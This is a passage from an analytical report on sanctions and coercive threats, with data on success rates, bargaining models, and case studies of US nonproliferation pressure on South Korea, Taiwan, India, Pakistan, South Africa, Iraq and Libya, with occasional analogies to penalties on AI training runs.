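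| Threats or sanctions counted | Period | Cases | Counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions on nuclear programmes under way | To the 2010s | 22 | Target halts the programme | 14% |
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's sanctions, nearly all imposed | To 1990 | 116 | Sanctions contribute to the result sought | 34% |
| Pape's recount of the same sanctions | To 1990 | 116 | Significant political concessions | 4% |
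| Threats of sanctions in TIES | 1945–2005 | 625 | Target gives in fully or partly | 21.4% |
| Imposed sanctions in TIES | 1945–2005 | 285 | Target gives in fully or partly | 32.6% |
| Military compellent threats | 1918–2001 | 210 | Full compliance | 41.4% |

The gap of 9 to 18 percentage points between military deterrence and compellence is consistent with the common view, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative. States choose when to make each kind of threat, and may choose differently for each. Deterrence successes are also easy to overcount. If a state receives a warning and does not attack, the warning looks successful even if the state never planned to attack. Critics made this complaint about an earlier dataset that Huth helped compile. A state that hands over territory after a threat is much less likely to have planned to do so anyway, so Sechser considers compellence data more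 reliable.

His own figures suggest that credibility matters. Compellent threats succeeded half the time when the challenger also mobilised or paraded its forces, but 12.5% of the time when it did not. Strength alone did not help, since nuclear-armed states succeeded in 18% of their threats against states without nuclear weapons, compared with 46% for all other threats. This fits the argument that targets fear what a powerful challenger will demand next.

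Petersen (1986) compared deterrence and compellence in 135 conflicts and concluded that deterring an immediate threat was usually no easier than compelling. Sechser reads the same study as showing that deterrent threats succeed more often, and he criticises how Petersen chose his cases. Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat, including the Egyptian and Syrian surprise attack on Israel in 1973, which came without a prior demand. He also counted faits accomplis, such as the Soviet missiles in Cuba, as compellent threats.

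Counting wars in this way makes compellence look less successful than it was, so correcting that error would strengthen Petersen's conclusion. Reclassifying the faits accomplis, however, could strengthen or weaken it.

Petersen and Miller can both be right, because they studied different moments. Petersen studied immediate threats, which are made when a state is already preparing to act, and so left out states that an earlier warning had deterred. Miller studied states that had not yet started. By this reasoning, a warning the day before a forbidden training run may work little better than a demand the day after, and a penalty fixed years in advance may work better than either.

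### When imposed sanctions still work

Hovi and colleagues ask why a target would defy a threat of sanctions and then give in once they are imposed. They conclude that imposed sanctions can work only if the target made a mistake and then discovers it, because a target that had judged everything correctly would have no new reason to give in. The target may have thought the sender was bluffing, underestimated the damage, or believed that sanctions would continue whatever it did.

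Their example of a supposed bluff dates from 1933, when the Soviet Union put six British citizens on trial for sabotage, espionage and bribery. Britain had threatened to act against Soviet imports unless Moscow averted the trial. The court convicted five of the six and jailed two. A week later Britain imposed a far-reaching embargo and said it would last only until the prisoners were home. Talks began by June, Moscow released the men shortly afterwards, and both sides lifted their measures. The sanctions had reversed a completed act, but Moscow could undo this one fully and lose little by doing so.

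Rhodesia's leaders made the second mistake by expecting sanctions to fade. Libya made the third, believing that Washington would block any lifting of sanctions, and partly for that reason refused to hand over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. Libya surrendered the men after the United Nations Security Council passed a resolution promising to suspend its sanctions once it did. Miller (2019) similarly recommends that in nuclear cases, relief should be prompt and meaningful once the two sides reach a bargain.

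The formal model by Hovi and his co-authors also shows that deterrence can weaken when a target can reduce the cost of sanctions by giving in early. *B* is again the value of the violation and *S* the full cost of sanctions, but a target that gives in early suffers only a fraction *β* of *S*. If the sender will impose either heavy sanctions or none, the target violates the rule whenever it puts the probability of sanctions below *B*/(*B* + *βS*), a threshold that rises as *β* falls.

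If *B* = 10 and *S* = 25, a target that can back out after suffering a fifth of the cost will take the risk unless it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 67%. If backing out takes so long that the target suffers half the cost, it will be deterred if it thinks the chance is above 44%.

The model assumes that giving in restores the original situation, and that the target loses only its gain from the violation and what it has already lost to sanctions. It therefore leaves out any losses from dismantling and capitulation, and anything that remains after the violation is reversed, such as what engineers have learned. Within these limits, the model implies that the sender should make any serious threat plain beforehand, because both sides do better if the violation never happens.

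### When the pressure wears off

These explanations treat sanctions as bargaining, in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. Morgan and Kobayashi tested that idea with six predictions from a model Morgan developed with Anne Miers in 1999, and found little support for any of them.

In the model, the sender does not know whether the target is weak and will give in once sanctions begin, or tough and will not. A target that defies the threat of very painful sanctions is probably tough, so the sender should be less likely to carry out such a threat. But in the TIES data, senders were more likely to impose sanctions that they expected to be painful. Under the model, targets should also give in more readily when the issue matters greatly to the sender, but in the data they gave in less.

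Morgan and Kobayashi used crude measures, inferring how much each side cared about an issue from its type and dividing expected costs into only two levels. Even so, they argue that the theory is at fault, because it treats the cost of sanctions as steady until the target complies and the cost stops. Companies adjust before then by finding new customers and suppliers or changing their business, and some close. Most of the damage may come during this adjustment, and lifting sanctions later may not repair it. Morgan and Kobayashi cite earlier research which found that targets who give in to imposed sanctions do so within months rather than years.

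If they are right, a sender that wants a completed violation undone loses leverage as time passes. In the worked example in the previous section, sanctions of 12 put pressure of 7.2 on the government. Suppose that 9 of the 12 is the cost of adjusting, and the government has already paid it. Complying would then save it only 3, and the pressure falls to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, too little even for a freeze. A government that has not yet broken the rule can still avoid the whole 12 by complying.

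### Stopping and undoing in the same count

A government that drops its plans because of a threat looks the same from outside as one that never had any. Miller addresses this problem by comparing states that depended heavily on the United States with states that did not, before and after the American threat became credible. He can estimate how much the threat reduced the odds of starting a programme, but he cannot identify which governments it deterred. TIES begins each episode with a particular threat or sanction, so it does not capture a standing law that every government obeys.

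The compellence counts also mix different demands. TIES includes any attempt to make a target change its policies, whether the target must stop doing something or start doing something new. Sechser groups demands for disputed land with demands to withdraw troops from it, although a state may have held the land for generations and sent the troops only recently. Miller's 22 nuclear cases include South Korea, which had an unfinished programme to abandon, and North Korea, which has tested bombs while under sanctions. The 14% success rate covers both kinds of case, and the rate for finished weapons alone could be lower.

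## South Korea and Taiwan: threats made before a weapon existed

South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure before either had built a bomb. Both wanted plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel as a reactor runs. To use it in a weapon, a state must separate it chemically from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. South Korea had only ordered such a plant when the United States intervened, while Taiwan already had a suitable reactor and a small laboratory.

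### South Korea: a plant on order

South Korean President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons program, Project 890, in the early 1970s. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified American records with commentary, Burr (2017) links the decision to the Nixon administration's withdrawal of 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. According to a late 1974 report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. American intelligence thought 1980 was more likely.

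The project depended on France for a reprocessing plant. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, date the contract to 12 April 1975. South Korean officials described the plant as a training laboratory. American officials calculated that if it ran for a year without interruption, it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

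When the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea in the late summer of 1975 to cancel its contract with a French company for a reprocessing plant, nobody had built any of the plant. France had already told Washington that it would not object to cancellation if South Korea paid the company's termination costs. South Korea had also ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring, partly because Canada made this a condition of selling it a reactor. The United States and Canada could each veto the reprocessing of fuel from reactors they supplied, so the plant would have had little fuel it could lawfully process.

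South Korea still refused. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told Sneider that cancelling would destroy his government's credibility with France, and he complained that Washington had not objected to reprocessing in Japan. Sneider replied that South Korea was endangering an American loan for its second power reactor, Kori-2. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington conceded that the plutonium figure was "devastating" and that cancellation "might be necessary". But on 23 October Lho refused again. According to U.S. Embassy Seoul's *ROKG Rejects Our Representations on Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a telegram sent the next day, Sneider warned him that Congress might go beyond rejecting the loan and the supply of fuel and act in many other areas where South Korea needed American support.

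Kissinger's advisers then had to work out why the threat had failed. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, a secret memorandum of 18 November, saw "an element of bluff" in South Korea's position and thought its leaders expected Washington to back down. The attached options paper also raised the possibility that Park understood how strongly the Americans objected and meant to go ahead anyway, buying reactors elsewhere. French companies were already discussing reactor sales with him.

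Habib and Lord recommended a more explicit threat. If South Korea went ahead with the plant, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, and future nuclear cooperation between the two governments would suffer. The threat was credible because the relevant congressional committees had already warned that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless South Korea dropped the plant. The memorandum ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, ending private nuclear trade or threatening the political and security relationship.

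Kissinger approved the tougher approach on 2 December. On 10 December Sneider told the deputy prime minister that the purchase would have "very adverse implications", according to a document list in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. A South Korean vice minister soon asked how far the United States would expand its help with civilian nuclear power. In *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a telegram of 19 December, the State Department told Sneider that the question might mean South Korea was reconsidering the plant, or that it was trying to extract more commitments while only deferring it. Sneider could offer talks on a factory to make reactor fuel. Washington would also accept a face-saving exchange, but before discussing the details it wanted an assurance that South Korea would abandon the plant.

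South Korea wanted assurances too. In a January 1976 telegram held by the National Security Archive, a senior official named Nam asks Sneider for more time and for promises of "positive actions" by the United States. He worried most about the reactor agreement that South Korea and Canada were due to sign on 26 January. Canada had become much more concerned about the French plant, and Nam doubted that his government could cancel the French contract by then. South Korea cancelled it that month, and The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that the Canadian agreement was also signed in January.

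Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had dealt the programme a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. But even after losing the plant, Park did not suspend Project 890 until December 1976, and some related work continued after that, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, which draws on a 1978 CIA report. Two members of Kissinger's staff had warned in 1975 that South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb after it lost the plant.

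### Taiwan: a reactor already running

Taiwan had got further than South Korea by the time the United States intervened. Its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research had a Canadian research reactor, which started up in 1973 and resembled the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The institute was also setting up a small reprocessing laboratory. In August 1976 American newspapers reported that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel. The following month Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised the American ambassador that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel.

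The promise did not satisfy the United States. After American experts visited the institute in early 1977, the United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing facilities and shut down the reactor while specialists examined the fuel. Taiwan risked losing American nuclear cooperation while it was building power stations that would run on American-supplied fuel. It complied, and the reactor later restarted under closer supervision.

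In the 1980s the institute secretly began building new shielded rooms where it could have separated plutonium. Its deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been informing the CIA, and he left for the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to abandon the new facility and close the reactor permanently. Taiwan did both.

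### What each government had to give up

The two governments conceded different things.

| | South Korea, 1975–76 | Taiwan, 1976–77 | Taiwan, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What existed | A contract for a reprocessing plant | A working reactor and a small reprocessing laboratory | A working reactor and an unfinished reprocessing facility |
| Demand | Cancel the contract | Dismantle the laboratory and suspend the reactor | Abandon the facility and close the reactor |
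| Dependence on the United States | Reactor credits, nuclear fuel, troops and a defence treaty | Nuclear fuel, weapons and a defence treaty | Nuclear fuel, weapons and access to the American market |
| Publicity | Secret talks, later leaked | Press reports before the concession | Press reports soon after the concession |

All three demands were formally compellent, because each programme had begun and the United States wanted it stopped. The South Korean demand is the closest to deterrence, because Sneider was asking Park not to acquire a plant he did not yet have. Under Sechser's test of material facts, a contract for a plant is still only a plan. Taiwan, by contrast, had to dismantle facilities it had already built.

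In these cases, the boundary between easy and hard demands fits better at the completion of a weapon than at the start of a programme. A boundary at the start would group them with demands to hand over finished bombs, although neither government yet had a weapon protecting it. Park still had to pay for the plant, run it long enough to collect plutonium, and design and test a weapon. By cancelling, he avoided nearly all of that expense and gave up only a chance of having a bomb some years later.

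An unfinished programme also made it easier to comply without visibly capitulating. Both governments denied wanting a bomb, so they could stop without admitting that they had given one up. Habib and Lord noted that Park had made no public commitment to the plant, and some of Kissinger's advisers wanted to approach the prime minister first so that Park could reverse the decision without becoming personally involved. By January 1976 Nam was telling Sneider that the science minister recognised the "prohibitive economic cost" of reprocessing, which gave South Korea a respectable reason to cancel, an excuse unavailable to a government that has publicly tested a bomb.

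It also mattered that the Americans had time to repeat their request. South Korea refused twice in the autumn of 1975 and gave way a few months later. In between, the Americans had time to make their threat more specific, recruit Canada and offer something in return. Their fallback was a five-year moratorium on the plant, which the options paper estimated would delay a South Korean bomb from the early to the mid-1980s. A training run that finishes within weeks would leave little time for such negotiations.

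But a weapons programme that is easy to stop is often easy to restart. South Korea's wider programme continued for almost a year after the cancellation, and Taiwan returned to reprocessing within about a decade of promising not to. Both kept their scientists' knowledge, and in 1977 Taiwan kept its reactor too. The United States had to keep watching both countries, and in Taiwan it relied on an informant inside the institute.

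Acting before a programme is complete does not guarantee success. Pakistan was also negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France and had no bomb yet, but it continued its programme despite American sanctions.

### Trade, protection or supply

Park depended on the United States partly for money, and the United States had used this leverage before for a commercial purpose. In 1969 it told South Korean officials that its Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, would not put equivalent money into other projects if a non-American company won the contract for their first power reactor, according to a cable quoted by Multinational Monitor (1982). Choi and Lee cite the political scientist Etel Solingen for the economic explanation. She argues that South Korea and Taiwan relied too heavily on an American-led world market to risk being shut out of it.

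The rival explanation is that South Korea and Taiwan stopped because they feared losing American military protection. Park's comments to the Washington Post in June 1975 support it. He said South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. Many historians whom Choi and Lee review conclude that he agreed to stop only after President Ford promised to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in the country. In the comparative study *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary also finds that a country is most likely to give up fuel-making technology when its leaders consider the American relationship vital and believe the technology would endanger it.

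The documents from late 1975 do not show an explicit threat to end the alliance. The November memorandum ruled one out and specified a financial penalty. South Korea could still have inferred that its security was at stake. A State Department memorandum of July 1975, also in the National Security Archive, warned that the plant could weaken domestic American support for the security relationship, and in October Sneider spoke of risks well beyond nuclear energy. According to the Nautilus Institute's account, the United States did threaten to rupture the alliance, especially over South Korea's nuclear activities after 1975. Such a threat could help explain why Park suspended the wider programme in December 1976, but it would not show that he cancelled the French contract for the same reason.

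Taiwan's 1988 decision is harder to attribute to fear of losing American troops or a defence treaty, because the United States had withdrawn its forces by 1979 and the treaty had lapsed at the start of 1980. But Taiwan still bought American weapons and hoped for American help against China, so its leaders had more to lose than trade and reactor fuel.

Choi and Lee offer a third explanation for South Korea, arguing that Park gave up the contract once it became clear that France would not honour it. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missile technology and was delaying approval of the plant. A South Korean nuclear official met the French company's representative in Japan on 10–12 December 1975 and learned that Giscard doubted South Korea's peaceful intentions.

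On this account, Park cancelled partly because his options were limited. If France was not going to deliver, he gave up very little by cancelling, and even a modest threat could have been enough. The timing doesn't show whether the French warning or the tougher American threat mattered more, because both reached South Korea in the same few days. They also reinforced each other. American diplomacy encouraged France to hold back, and without a French plant, South Korea had less reason to risk the Kori-2 credits and the Canadian reactor.

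## India and Pakistan, 1998: sanctions after the nuclear tests

India and Pakistan got much closer to a bomb than South Korea or Taiwan did. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan could probably build one by the end of the 1980s. The United States could no longer keep either country from acquiring the capability, but it could still try to stop them from testing. American law specified in advance the penalty for a test, but both countries tested in May 1998.

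### A penalty fixed in advance

The law is known as the Glenn Amendment. Congress first passed it in 1977 and strengthened it in 1994. As Grimmett (2001) explains in *Nuclear Sanctions*, a legal study written for Congress, it covers any country that explodes a nuclear device and had not already done so before 1967. Once the president determined that such a country had tested, he had to impose these sanctions "forthwith":

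- end foreign aid, apart from humanitarian and food aid
- end arms sales and military financing
- refuse government credit and loan guarantees
- oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF)
- bar American banks from lending to the country's government, except to buy food
- restrict exports of sensitive technology.

The president could delay the sanctions by 30 days of congressional session but could not waive them on his own authority. The law also had no procedure for ending them, so lifting them would apparently take a new act of Congress.

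Presidents often have reasons not to punish a useful partner. American aid to Pakistan in the 1980s, for example, depended on presidential waivers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). A law that removes the president's discretion should make the threat easier to believe. Treverton describes such automatic sanctions as a way for a government to tie its own hands. In the earlier worked example, making sanctions certain instead of 60% likely would reduce the sanctions needed for deterrence from 10 to 6.

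Automatic sanctions also need a clear trigger. A nuclear test is a single event that is hard to hide, and both governments announced theirs. A law that punished AI training runs would need a trigger that is equally hard to dispute.

The threat may have worked once. In December 1995, after signs of activity at India's Pokhran test site, the American ambassador showed Prime Minister Narasimha Rao satellite photographs and argued that the sanctions, now mandatory, would damage India's economy and Rao's chances in the coming election. Rao promised not to test. Treverton adds that Rao may only have wanted the political benefit of seeming ready to test, in which case the threat had less effect than it appeared to.

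### Why the law did not deter India

The law was the same in 1998, but India now had more reasons to test. Countries had agreed on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and hoped to bring it into force by September 1999. According to Treverton, the Indian government believed that testing would then become prohibitively costly, because the treaty's members would all impose sanctions. This expectation gave India a reason to test before the treaty took effect.

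In April 1998 Pakistan test-fired its Ghauri missile, and Treverton dates India's decision to test to two days after the launch. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had come to power the previous month after campaigning for nuclear weapons. It led a fragile coalition, and many analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* thought it timed the tests to strengthen its hold on power.

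India also expected a limited American response, because the United States had other interests in the country, including trade and investment. The law made it nearly certain that sanctions would start, because it left the president almost no discretion. But Congress could still lift them, so nobody could be certain how long they would last. In the worked example, sanctions that are certain to cost the target 12 would easily deter it. If the target expects Congress to lift them before they have cost it 6, it goes ahead.

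The United States also had no chance in 1998 to repeat its 1995 warning. Indian leaders reportedly assured visiting American officials in April that they planned no imminent change in nuclear policy, and the tests took American intelligence completely by surprise. Although the law was already in force in 1995, Rao gave his promise only after an ambassador had explained what it would do to India and to him.

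### Seventeen days in May

India announced three underground tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May, the first time a president had used the law. The next day Japan suspended aid loans reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, and Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark announced measures of their own.

Clinton then sent a team led by Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott to Pakistan to persuade its government not to respond with nuclear tests of its own. It was unclear what the team could offer. The Congressional Research Service mentions settling the dispute over F-16 fighter aircraft, which the United States had failed to deliver after cutting off aid in 1990. Anthony Zinni, the American general responsible for the region, later called the trip a "mission impossible", according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine on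 the region's security.

Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. Clinton announced sanctions on 28 May and signed the formal order two days later.

Disbelief in the threat of sanctions explains Pakistan's decision less well than India's, because Pakistan had just seen the United States punish India within two days. The security scholar Feroz Khan, cited in South Asian Voices, argues that the army and foreign office knew sanctions would follow but thought that not testing would endanger the country. Pakistan's leaders may still have hoped for a milder penalty than India's. The Congressional Research Service suggests that they could have expected more sympathy because they tested second.

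India's tests had also made it harder for Pakistan not to test. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif faced a public that expected an answer and a rival that had just demonstrated its weapons. The United States had little aid left to withdraw, because a separate law had already ended most assistance to Pakistan over its weapons programme. Pakistan had therefore incurred part of the penalty for testing before it tested. Almost every government condemned India's tests, but only a few imposed any penalty, the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

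The threat therefore failed in India partly because its leaders expected sanctions to be mild and brief. It failed in Pakistan mainly because the government believed the threat but still thought a test was worth the sanctions. Making the American law more automatic would have done little to change that.

### From ending the programmes to limiting them

After the tests, the demands changed from deterrence to compellence. On 6 June, the UN Security Council adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, which demanded that India and Pakistan refrain from further tests. It also called on them to stop their nuclear weapons programmes and urged them to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they could do only as states without nuclear weapons. This was a call for rollback, but the Council attached no sanctions. According to the United Nations' record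 of the meeting, *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted*, Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said the economic sanctions that some countries had already imposed were unjustified.

The United States voted for the resolution but negotiated for much less. In *U.S. Diplomacy in South Asia*, a speech given that November, Talbott (1998) kept membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a distant goal and listed five practical steps to take first. He conceded that neither India nor Pakistan would change its defence programme under duress.

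| Subject | Resolution 1172 | American request | Response by November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | Stop them and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same, as a long-term goal | Both refused |
| Nuclear tests | No more tests; join the test ban without conditions | Sign and ratify the test ban | Both paused testing and promised to move towards the treaty by September 1999 |
| Material for bombs | Stop producing it | Stop producing it while a treaty is negotiated | Both joined the treaty talks but did not agree to stop production |
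| Missiles and deployment | Deploy no nuclear weapons; stop developing missiles that could carry them | Limit missile development, flight tests and storage, and the basing of aircraft | No agreed limits |
| Exports | Confirm policies against spreading weapons technology | Tighten export controls | Both agreed to tighten controls |
| Relations with each other | Resume talks, including on Kashmir | Hold regular high-level talks | Talks resumed in October |

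The two governments conceded less than a freeze, since both could keep making material for bombs. Even the pause in testing was a small concession. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the Indian parliament in August that India could keep its deterrent credible without further tests. Outside experts disagreed about whether five tests were enough, but the Indian government had completed the series it said it had planned.

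The promises on the test ban treaty were also weak. Both countries attached conditions that would probably keep them out of it, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998). Neither had signed by September 1999, and the US Senate rejected the treaty a month later. By then Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held territory in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and American diplomats had turned to preventing a war.

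### What the sanctions cost and why they ended

The sanctions did little damage to India. The United States and its partners postponed $1.17 billion in loans from international institutions, and investors lost confidence. But the Asian financial crisis and India's own policies also contributed to its economic difficulties. In September 1999 the US International Trade Commission concluded that the American sanctions had a "relatively minimal" overall effect on India and a more pronounced one on Pakistan. It added that their effects were hard to separate from those of other events, including other countries' sanctions.

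Pakistan was more vulnerable than India because it had a smaller economy and $32 billion of foreign debt, and by July 1998 it was at risk of default. The United States then said it would no longer oppose IMF loans to Pakistan. In a statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Eases India & Pakistan Sanctions* (1998), the White House later insisted that it was responding only to the financial emergency. The Congressional Research Service, however, cites reports that Pakistan agreed to the talks on bomb material because of the American decision. Either way, the United States relaxed the pressure where it was strongest, because it wanted to punish Pakistan for testing but not to bankrupt a nuclear-armed state.

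American exporters were also losing business. The law had no exemption for the government credits that helped foreign buyers pay for American crops, and Pakistan was about to buy 365,000 tonnes of wheat. In late June the Senate set up a task force to reconsider the sanctions. An exemption for the credits became law on 14 July, one day before bidding for the wheat contract closed, and in October Congress let the president waive many of the sanctions for a year.

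Clinton used this authority in November to restore trade finance, bank lending and military training in response to the promises on testing, exports and negotiations. The Arms Control Association noted that the ban on arms sales remained, as did American opposition to most international lending.

In October 1999 Congress gave the president power to waive all the sanctions indefinitely. By August 2001 the new Bush administration was considering further relief, mainly for India. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States needed Pakistan's help against terrorism, and on 22 September President Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries, although neither had given up its nuclear weapons. Some restrictions on Pakistan stayed in place because of its 1999 military coup, its debts and its missile trade.

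The original law was better suited to deterring a test than to bargaining after one. As in the earlier model, a target has no reason to comply if sanctions will stay in place whatever it does. Talbott had nothing to offer until Congress made relief possible, but this also showed other governments that the penalty was negotiable.

The 1999 law partly resolved this conflict. Its waivers would lapse if a country tested again, so India and Pakistan could escape the penalty for their 1998 tests but would still face one for any further test. Neither country had tested again by the time the sanctions ended. The threat may have helped, although neither government had an obvious need for another test in those years.

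### Punishment and norm signalling

In his November speech, Talbott gave three reasons for the sanctions: the law required them, they would discourage other states from seeking nuclear weapons, and they kept faith with states that could have built a bomb but had chosen not to. None of these reasons depends on India or Pakistan changing course. The State Department's list of aims in June included influencing the two governments, but the first aim listed was to send "a strong message to would-be nuclear testers".

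The political scientist Kim Richard Nossal argued in 1989 that critics misjudge many sanctions by asking only whether the target gave in. A government can also use sanctions as punishment, to harm a wrongdoer for what it has done. Such sanctions can succeed even if they change nothing, as long as the wrongdoer suffers. They can also end once it has suffered enough, whereas coercive sanctions are supposed to last until the target complies. If the 1998 sanctions were punishment, the United States could ease them after six months without admitting defeat. But India's punishment was light, and the United States ended it for reasons that had little to do with what India deserved.

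Norm signalling differs from punishment because it depends on how other governments react. In his studies of sanctions, Francesco Giumelli treats coercing, constraining and signalling, the three purposes introduced earlier, as separate and needing separate tests. The measures of 1998 served all three. Restrictions on bank loans and trade finance were mainly coercive, since the United States could lift them in return for concessions. Controls on nuclear and missile equipment constrained the two programmes whether or not their governments gave way. The Bureau of Export Administration, the American agency that ran those controls, also described them as a strong message of disapproval.

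The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars, applied the same division to UN measures such as asset freezes and travel bans. It judged that coercion worked in about a tenth of the episodes it studied, and that constraint and signalling each worked in somewhat more than a quarter. These figures fit the view that sanctions do more to mark a violation than to undo it. But the consortium judged a signal largely by how clearly the sender stated the rule and stigmatised the target, so a signal it counted as successful may not have deterred anyone. The figures also cover only measures that the Security Council agreed on, and the Council imposed no sanctions on India or Pakistan in 1998.

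### What other governments could conclude

The Clinton administration saw the danger of seeming to reward the tests and insisted that India and Pakistan could not, in the Arms Control Association's words, "test their way" to recognition as nuclear-weapon states. Talbott said in his speech that the two countries would not receive the full benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards (inspections and accounting of nuclear material) on all their nuclear activities.

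In July 2005 the United States offered India much of what Talbott had said India would forgo. President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for civil nuclear trade, under which India would place its civilian reactors under safeguards and keep its military facilities outside them. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from its main restriction, and the United States and India signed their agreement the following month. The exemption and the agreement allowed India to buy foreign reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons.

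India resisted the demand to disarm, waited for attention to shift, and ended up with better access to nuclear trade than it had before the tests. It was also a large market and a democracy that Washington wanted as a partner in Asia. Pakistan tested in the same month, suffered more and received no comparable agreement. A government that studied only India could reasonably conclude that the penalties for testing are temporary, but Pakistan's experience would have been a better guide for a small state that depended on foreign loans.

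It is harder to show that anyone drew either lesson. The next country to test, North Korea in 2006, was already under American sanctions and had little trade with the United States to lose. On Miller's evidence, the threat of sanctions was already restraining some governments, and these were the most likely to take the warning seriously. If the 1998 sanctions reinforced that restraint, the effect would be invisible. Easing the sanctions early weakened the signal, but imposing no penalty would have shown those governments that the American threat was empty.

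## South Africa, Iraq and Libya: does giving up the weapons end the sanctions?

India and Pakistan kept their nuclear weapons and were free of most of the sanctions in just over three years. South Africa, Iraq and Libya gave up their weapons or weapons programmes while under sanctions. South Africa got relief only after it had also begun to dismantle apartheid. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and was still under sanctions when American-led forces invaded in 2003. Libya traded its programme for relief, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow its leader.

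### The assurance dilemma

As Pauly describes the assurance dilemma, steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of relief less believable. The Glenn Amendment, for example, made American sanctions for a nuclear test more certain but also harder to lift. Recruiting allies makes sanctions heavier, but each ally can then decide for itself when to lift its own.

Sometimes the target is right to suspect that the sender wants to overthrow it and is only pretending to bargain. But even a sincere sender may fail to deliver relief, for several reasons:

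- It has made more than one demand and attached the same sanctions to all of them, so meeting one demand brings no relief.
- Someone else, such as a legislature or an ally, can keep the sanctions going.
- The concession reveals something so alarming that the sender changes its mind.

Pauly's remedies are to attach separate sanctions to each demand, to keep possible spoilers out of the bargaining, and to show the target how much the sender already knows.

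Bundling demands can lead a government to refuse one it would have accepted separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 15 by giving up its bomb and 60 by changing how it treats part of its population. It loses 40 from sanctions, and it fully trusts the sender to lift them once it has met both demands. It refuses both, because it would lose 75 by complying and only 40 by refusing. If the sender instead ties sanctions worth 25 to the bomb and sanctions worth 15 to the other policy, the government gives up the bomb. The sender then has only 15 left to press the other demand, and people who care most about that demand may not accept the bargain.

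New demands can have the same effect as bundled ones. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, describes the 1941 American oil embargo on Japan, which had got about 80% of its oil from the United States. When Japan's ambassador offered concessions in late August and early September, President Roosevelt added conditions, and in late November his government made ten more demands. The chapter accepts that Japanese militarism also helped cause the war, but argues that Japan's leaders had come to believe the embargo would continue whatever they conceded.

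### The evidence from inside the governments

Pauly has evidence from inside governments, which Miller lacked. For South Africa he uses the apartheid government's own documents and the records of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. For Iraq he uses Saddam Hussein's recordings of meetings with his advisers, which American-led forces captured in 2003. The Libyan evidence is thinner, because nobody knows what became of the government's archives after the civil war of 2011. For Libya he relies on public statements, interviews that the scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer held with Libyan officials before the war, and the memories of American and British negotiators.

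At points where each government had to decide how to respond, he rates how much it believed the threat and how much it believed the promise of relief. The ratings compare moments within one case, so "higher" means higher than earlier in the same case.

| State and date | Belief in the threat | Belief in the promise | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | High | Medium | Cancelled a test but kept its programme |
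| South Africa, 1985 | High | Low | Continued building bombs |
| Iraq, 1991 | High | High | Destroyed weapons and admitted inspectors |
| Iraq, 1996–98 | High | Low | Ended inspections |
| Iraq, 2002 | Higher | Low | Readmitted inspectors |
| Libya, 2001 | Higher | Low | Bought more nuclear equipment |
| Libya, December 2003 | Higher | High | Gave up its programme |

In Pauly's ratings for the three states, Iraq's concession in 2002 is the only one made despite a weak promise. But the ratings are his own judgements, and he knew the outcomes when he made them. Leaders who wanted to keep a weapon also had a reason to claim that giving it up would bring them nothing.

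The ratings also show that the dilemma tends to arise, but not in every case. Iraq in 1991 and Libya in December 2003 believed both the threat and the promise. In the survey experiment described earlier, a sender's power likewise raised belief in its threat more than it lowered belief in its promise.

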